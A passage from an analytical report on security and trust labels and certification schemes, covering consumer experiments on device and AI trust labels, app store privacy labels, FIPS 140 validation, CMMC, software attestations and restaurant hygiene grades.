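Both teams took precautions against exaggerated answers. Johnson and colleagues warned participants that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and did not tell them the study was about labels. The coupons were a stronger precaution but relied on deception, because the new device did not exist and everyone got $10 instead. That should not have affected the answers of people who believed the offer. The sample is a bigger problem. Of about 250 people who completed the screening for the three-speaker comparison, only 68 answered the main survey and 50 remained in the analysis. Participants had to be at least moderately interested in buying the speaker, and they may have had more patience with small print than most shoppers.

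People's ranking of the labels is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts. A maker should not expect to charge $38 more for a $60 speaker because of its label.

### Bad labels and missing labels

The two experiments had opposite results for labels that give bad news. British participants were twice as likely to choose a device with a label disclosing a short support period and data sharing as an identical device with no label. American participants would pay much less for a speaker with a bad label than for one with no information.

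The most likely explanation is that the Americans could compare the good and bad labels for the same product, after learning what each entry meant. Each British participant saw only one label, and nothing on the information label showed how good the device could have been. A date for the end of support may look reassuring to someone who does not know that other devices are supported for longer. The results for the grades support this explanation, because G, which is obviously the bottom of the scale, was the only label that made people less likely to choose a device. A label that lists facts should therefore also show how they compare with those of other products.

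In the American study, 15 of the 50 participants said they would assume a product with no label was similar to others on the market. This is a problem for voluntary schemes, because with such buyers the maker of a bad speaker does better by disclosing nothing. If buyers assumed the worst about every unlabeled product, makers of all but the worst products would want a label. Emami-Naeini and colleagues conclude that labels should be mandatory, which makes sense for labels that can disclose a product's weaknesses. But requiring a label that only good products can earn would amount to banning the rest.

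Few people seem to wonder who checked the product. In the British experiment, 250 people suggested improvements to the graded labels. Almost half asked for more explanation of the grades and what they measured, but only 4%, about ten people, wanted to know how the label was accredited, for example whether the maker had declared it or someone independent had verified it. More people would probably care if someone raised the issue. The Swiss participants, whose interviews lasted at least an hour, strongly emphasized independence.

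### Privacy labels in app stores

App store downloads provide evidence that some people act on labels outside experiments. Since December 2020, Apple has required developers to declare on an app's store page what data the app collects. Bian, Ma and Tang compared iPhone apps with their Android counterparts, which had no such labels at the time. They estimated that a typical app's weekly iPhone downloads fell by about 14% relative to its Android version after its label appeared. Apple introduced other well-publicized privacy measures in the same period, so the labels may not explain the whole fall.

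Many of the labels were wrong. In a 2022 study, Koch and colleagues recorded the data that 1,687 iPhone apps sent over the internet. At least 276 (16%) sent data that their labels did not declare. In 2023 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compared Google's similar labels for 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%.

Some of these errors are probably unintentional, since developers often build apps with other companies' code and may not know all the data it collects. But if an accurate label reduces an app's downloads by 14%, developers have an incentive to omit some of what their apps collect. Checking self-declared labels becomes more important as customers rely on them more.

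### Labels on AI systems

Early evidence that labels raise trust in AI came from the second part of the Swiss study, a survey of 302 people whose mix of ages and genders matched the population's. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as recommending music. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated the same systems again as if the systems had the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the systems rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively.

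This evidence is fairly weak because no group gave a second rating without a label. People who read about a label and then answer the same question again can guess what the researchers expect.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, fixed this by showing the label to some participants, chosen at random, and not to others. In the first two studies, people imagined applying for a job through MyJob, a fictional AI system that decides whom to invite for an interview. They rated it on seven-point scales. The figures below show how much the label raised their belief in the system's competence and their intention to use such systems.

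| Study | Participants | Label | Belief in competence | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128, through social media and direct messages | Simple | +1.0 | +1.1 |
| 2 | 232, recruited the same way | Simple | +2.1 | +2.2 |
| 2 | As above | Lists seven principles of trustworthy AI | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| 3 | 846, similar to the UK population | Lists seven principles of trustworthy AI | +0.8 | +0.6 |

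The simple label's effect was twice as large in the second study as in the first, although the scenario was the same. The effect was smallest in the third study, which had by far the largest and most representative sample. Participants in that study were also told explicitly when a system had no certificate, which should have made the difference larger, if anything. Its figures are therefore the best guide. An increase of 0.6 points on a seven-point scale is still useful to a company, but it is much smaller than an increase of 2.5.

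After rating the first system, each participant in the third study also rated a second one that had no label. Those who had just seen a labelled system rated the second one 0.3 points lower, for both competence and intention to use, than those who had not. Certification may therefore help a company both by making its own product look better and by making its competitors' products look worse. The lower ratings are fair if the competitors failed the evaluation, but not if they could not afford it or are still waiting for a laboratory.

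People who do not yet know that a label exists may place some trust in unlabelled products without any evidence. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025), 102 people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with labels showing low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose with each level, and unlabelled products received about the same ratings as those with the intermediate label. A follow-up with 100 people and more realistic product pages, *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), found the same pattern for trust, acceptance and intention to use. Higher levels did not improve people's opinion of the brand.

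In the 2025 experiment, people gave their ratings without a label before they had heard of the labels. The experiment therefore can't show how they would treat an unlabelled fridge in a shop where other fridges have labels. The British results suggest that they would trust it somewhat less than they did before hearing of the labels.

Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them. This may help explain the positive results of de Almeida and colleagues, who told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. A new label from an unknown issuer might have much less effect.

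### Whether the trust is deserved

The AI systems in the Swiss, British and Pfeuffer experiments were all hypothetical, so their real quality could not affect anyone's trust. The experiments show that people believe labels, which can help or harm them depending on whether the labels are accurate. A mark from a strict check deserves much more trust than one from a lenient check, but the two could look identical to buyers.

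Researchers could invent two marks, tell participants how often each one's evaluators pass an unsafe product, and test whether participants put more trust in the mark with the lower rate. They could then put these rates on a web page that people reach by scanning a code, as the American device label does with its details, and count how many people look. Trust in the issuer is an imperfect substitute for this information. TRUSTe's seal, for example, kept its good reputation for years while the company skipped its reviews.

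Labels also raise trust in things that the evaluators never checked. The Swiss participants trusted high-stakes AI more after seeing a label that included no measure of accuracy. de Almeida and colleagues measured emotional trust in a hiring program with statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being", and the label increased agreement by 0.8 to 2.0 points in all three studies. No laboratory can certify that a program cares about applicants. Participants might have meant only that the company had taken some care, but many certificates don't cover that either.

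### Whether marks make people careless

Marks are partly meant to save people from having to check everything themselves, and the Swiss interviewees welcomed this. Some also worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust".

A mark can do harm even if certified products are better, because users may check them less. Suppose an AI assistant makes mistakes in 20% of its answers and its users catch half of them, so they rely on a wrong answer 10% of the time. If a mark leads users to catch only a quarter of mistakes, the certified assistant needs an error rate of about 13% or lower to keep that figure at 10%. With an error rate of 15%, it would be more accurate than the uncertified assistant, but its users would rely on a wrong answer about 11% of the time.

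To test whether the label gave people a false sense of security, Johnson and colleagues asked them how likely it was that a labelled device could be hacked. Even for grade A, the average answer was 43%, so few people thought that a label made a device immune. This is reassuring, but the researchers did not ask the same question about a device with no label, so the answers can't show how much the label reduced people's concern about hacking. They also asked only about beliefs, and someone who thinks a camera might be hacked may still not bother to change its password.

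The studies of AI labels by Scharowski, de Almeida and Pfeuffer have the same limitation. They measured trust and intentions, but not whether people checked the system's work. A better experiment would give people a working assistant whose answers contain deliberate mistakes, show the mark to a random half of the participants, and count how many mistakes each group catches. For devices, researchers could follow buyers of marked and unmarked products for a year and compare how many changed the default password or installed updates. Makers already have much of this data, because many devices check the maker's servers for updates.

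Users may stop overtrusting a certified product when they can see it fail. OwnYourAI, a vendor's website, summarises research in which unreliable performance reduced trust more sharply when the AI system was certified, because certification had raised people's expectations. This account is second-hand, but the result is plausible. Users of a certified translation program will soon notice if its translations make no sense. But people may never find out that their camera was hacked or that a certified program wrongly rejected their job application, so they will not learn from experience to trust the mark less.

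## How marks affect organisations that buy and make software

An organisation can make a certificate a condition of sale by refusing to consider any product that lacks one. A maker without the certificate then has no chance of winning the contract, though it can still sell to shoppers who overlook labels.

When a government requires suppliers to hold a certificate, a high price favours large suppliers as well as secure ones. Suppose a company makes a 10% profit on government sales of $2 million a year, or $600,000 over three years. It would pay $100,000 for a certificate that lasts three years. A $600,000 certificate would take all of that profit, so the company would have no reason to stay in the market. A company with the same profit margin and ten times the sales would pay either price.

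### Validated cryptography

US federal agencies follow this kind of rule when they buy encryption. If an agency requires cryptography to protect its data, the cryptographic module must be validated under FIPS 140, the standard that the IBM 4758 met. NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as if it were plain text. The rule is crude, since it excludes even an excellent new library until someone validates it. But a purchasing officer who knows nothing about cryptography can apply it by checking a public list.

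A laboratory tests the module, and the government then reviews the laboratory's report. Lawlor (2025), in a talk for the test laboratory Lightship Security, said that a typical validation at the lowest level takes about a year, of which testing takes only two to four months. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) puts the average at 12 to 18 months. For devices that store cryptographic keys, ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that validation takes 18 to 30 months and can easily cost more than $200,000.

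The queue shrank from 217 modules on 10 August 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), to 182 on 24 November, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026). More than a quarter of the modules named on the November list were waiting for a laboratory to deal with reviewers' comments, so hiring more government reviewers would not remove all the delay. NIST acknowledges that makers, laboratories and reviewers all have too few staff for the work, and that this limits which products agencies can buy. It is trying to automate part of the process.

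Delays are more costly when old certificates expire. NIST scheduled all certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, and agencies may not buy from that list. A maker still waiting for its new certificate then could lose federal sales even though its product is no less secure.

### Certification for defence contractors

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) applies a condition of sale to organisations instead of products. The US Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Since 2016 the department has required companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements. In 2019 its inspector general found that companies did not consistently meet them, and the following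 year the department created CMMC to check compliance.

The official in charge of a project chooses one of three levels according to how sensitive the project's data are. The contracting officer puts that level in the invitation to bid, and a company must have reached that level by the time it wins the contract. At Level 1, companies assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements, and for defence-related information an accredited outside firm must assess the company every three years. At Level 3, government assessors check 24 more.

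Self-assessments began in November 2025, and outside assessments were due to follow on 10 November 2026. In July 2026 the department, now also called the Department of War, suspended the second phase. In a companion memo, it told officials to remove requirements for outside certification from invitations to bid and existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Contractors must still protect the data and assess themselves, and the government will inspect some of them, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026).

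Officials gave two main reasons in the suspension memo, which SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC* quotes: costs that drove small firms away, and a severe shortage of assessors. The cost estimates vary enormously because they cover different things:

| Source of estimate | What it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department, 2021 | The assessment, depending on its type | $4,042–117,768 |
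| PreVeil, a software vendor | An outside assessment of a small or medium-sized firm | $30,000–50,000 |
| SBA (2026), the US agency for small businesses | Total compliance with a self-assessment | $388,600 |
| SBA | Total compliance with an outside assessment | $593,800 |

According to the SBA's figures, a small firm that assesses itself spends about two-thirds as much as one that pays an outside assessor. Most of the expense therefore comes from meeting the requirements, which contractors have had to do since 2016. If the suspension saves a company much more than a third of the cost, the company probably isn't meeting the requirements.

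The shortage of assessors is also less clear than the memo suggests. The SBA compares more than 120,000 small businesses with about 100 approved assessors, but some of those businesses would have been allowed to assess themselves. ISI's *CMMC Bottleneck*, from a company that sells compliance services, reports that assessors completed 125 certifications in February 2026 but had capacity for 1,496. At full capacity, they could have certified about 54,000 companies in three years, after which the first certificates would need renewing. That might not have been enough once every contract required a certificate. But in early 2026 the main obstacle seems to have been that few contractors were ready, even though the requirements had taken effect ten years earlier.

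About 2,000 contractors have obtained Level 2 certificates since early 2025, according to The Cyber AB (2026), the programme's accreditation body. The department then took away the advantage over competitors that these contractors had paid for, which may discourage companies from signing up early for the next scheme. The Cyber AB, which has an obvious interest in the programme's survival, wants the department to preserve the value of the certificates.

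The department received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments on reform, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Contractors with complaints had more reason to respond, so this is weak evidence of what contractors in general think. In October the reform task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). A good replacement might be unannounced government inspections of randomly chosen contractors, with serious penalties for false self-assessments. This would cost most small firms nothing extra, and the Gujarat experiment suggests random checks can work well.

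### The supplier attestation

The US government also dropped a much lighter requirement on 23 January 2026, when the White House budget office rescinded a policy from September 2022. The policy had required agencies to obtain a self-declaration from software producers that they followed certain secure development practices. From March 2024 there was a standard government form for this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026), each agency may now decide whether to use the form.

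The office's director, Russell Vought, criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments", as quoted in MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. He also wrote that the policy had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their needs and had neglected insecure hardware.

"Unproven" is fair, because a signed form is weak evidence of what a company's programmers do, but "burdensome" is more doubtful. Lipner writes in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that SAFECode, an industry group for software security, did not find the attestation especially burdensome and was mainly concerned that the form covered too few practices. Lipner reasons that a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements already. For such companies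 the form took little work but changed little, while any real burden fell on those that had to improve their practices. Replacing one form with different requests from dozens of agencies could also increase the paperwork, and Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty for sellers.

### Corporate buyers and insurers

Private companies set conditions of sale too, most often by asking suppliers for a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. A procurement team could read the report, pay more for a supplier with a better one, or just tick a box. The little public evidence on how often each happens points towards box-ticking. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), a study of how certification schemes work, found that makers sometimes arrive at a Common Criteria evaluation with a finished product and sales that depend on the certificate. Those customers evidently care whether the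 certificate exists, even if they also read the report behind it. If the allegations against Delve are true, many buyers also accepted worthless reports, though a buyer who sees only one report can't tell that hundreds of others are nearly identical.

Insurers have a better reason to examine certificates closely, because they pay when one turns out to be wrong. Some Cyber Essentials certificates come with free insurance, which shows that an insurer will sometimes cover a firm because it is certified. It doesn't show that the insurer reads the assessment, or that certified firms get a discount on ordinary policies. Researchers could find out by comparing premiums for similar companies with and without a certificate, and by checking whether premiums depend on the problems an auditor listed.

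For AI, the evidence so far consists mainly of predictions. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that Miles Brundage, whose institute promotes independent AI audits, thinks insurers and large corporate customers may come to demand them. He said in January 2026 that insurers were moving quickly. One specialised insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, is writing its own standards and has donated to the institute because it sees audits as a way to check compliance. There is no good evidence yet that insurers in general require AI audits.

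Insurers would find it difficult at first to require certificates. An insurer can adjust its premiums for a certificate only if it knows how much certified customers lose compared with others, and there have been few insured losses from AI to learn from. It might still ask for an audit to exclude the worst applicants.

### Whether makers improve their products

When passing an assessment is a condition of sale, makers have a strong reason to pass, but they can do so by improving either their security or their paperwork. The Cyber AB had to pass the same kind of assessment as the contractors and describes doing both. It admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and the official one that followed, partly because IT staff who report a problem to their managers may seem to be confessing to a failure. It says multi-factor authentication, which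 requires a second proof of identity at login, reduced risk the most. But it also ran exercises solely to satisfy the assessors and wrote policies to match their preferred wording. Its complaints about paperwork are more convincing than its praise for outside assessment, because only the praise serves its own interests.

When a product is evaluated affects how much its maker can improve it. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification*, evaluators of aviation products are involved from the start of development, which usually takes three to five years. Common Criteria evaluators often see a product only once it is finished, when its design is hard to change. After certification, makers may avoid improvements that would invalidate the certificate, according to *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020).

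No published study seems to compare device security before and after Singapore introduced its label, or before and after the UK's device security law took effect on 29 April 2024. The UK law bans easily guessed default passwords. It also requires makers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long security updates will continue.

Researchers could test whether Britain's law improved devices by examining the software of devices released before and after it. If default passwords improved much more than something the law does not cover, such as outdated components, the law would be the most likely cause. Comparing Britain with other countries would not be enough, because makers often sell the same model everywhere, so the law may have improved devices elsewhere too.

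### Restaurant hygiene grades

The best-known measurements of how marks change sellers' behaviour come from restaurants. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades of A, B or C in their windows. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose afterwards. Revenue also began to depend on hygiene, rising by 5.7% for restaurants with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and falling by 1% for those with a C.

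Their most striking result was a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness compared with the rest of California. They concluded that customers' move to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so restaurants must have become cleaner. Regulators and economists have often cited this as proof that a simple label can make sellers improve.

In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that the apparent health benefit disappeared with better data and methods. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades began. If an outbreak raises admissions from 100 to 125, their return to 100 looks like a 20% improvement, whatever the restaurants do. The researchers also found the same apparent benefit in other southern counties that had not changed their grading.

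The grades may still have improved hygiene, but the rise in inspection scores can't show whether they did, because inspectors may become more lenient when one lost point would drop a restaurant below an A. A software certifier who reports that more products pass each year has the same problem. Schemes need a measure of success that neither the maker nor the evaluator controls, such as the number of devices that attackers take over.

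Hygiene grades also had advantages that software marks lack. Every restaurant had to display one, customers saw it at the door, and a dirty kitchen is fairly cheap to clean. If the health benefits are in doubt even there, it would be unwise to assume similar benefits from a voluntary label on a camera.

### Small firms and open-source projects

Most of the cost of certification is the same however many copies a maker sells. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) gives an average of $250,000 for a Common Criteria certificate. That adds 25 cents per unit for a company that sells a million, but $25 for one that sells 10,000. CMMC has a similar problem. PreVeil complains that every assessment requires a team of three assessors, whatever the size of the company. Allowing smaller teams for smaller companies would be an easy improvement.

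Small firms also find it harder to survive the wait for evaluation. In *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022), about 61% of participants agreed that Common Criteria evaluation takes too long compared with a product's life cycle. A large company can rely on income from its other products in the meantime, but a start-up with one product may run out of money.

The Cyber AB replies that small firms can cope. About 80% of CMMC's approved assessment firms are small businesses, and they had to meet the same 110 requirements as contractors. But these firms specialise in compliance and needed to pass to sell assessments, whereas a machine shop that makes aircraft brackets has neither the expertise nor the same incentive.

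Open-source projects struggle most to get certified because they have no sales to pay for it. Companies that sell products built on the software often pay instead, which can lead to repeated work. In November 2026, the government's FIPS 140 queue included separate modules named after OpenSSL, a free encryption library, from Canonical, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oracle, SAP and Wind River. Each company may have changed the code, but reviewers are probably examining much of the same code several times.

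A shared validation would be cheaper. Geomys, a company of open-source maintainers, is seeking one for the cryptographic module of the programming language Go, which developers can select for their own programs. Its newsletter, *Go FIPS 140-3*, shows how hard it is to keep validation up to date with new releases. Version 1.26.0 had shipped and passed its functional tests, but Geomys could not submit it until it received a separate certificate for the module's source of randomness. Reviewers had still not sent their first comments on an earlier submission.
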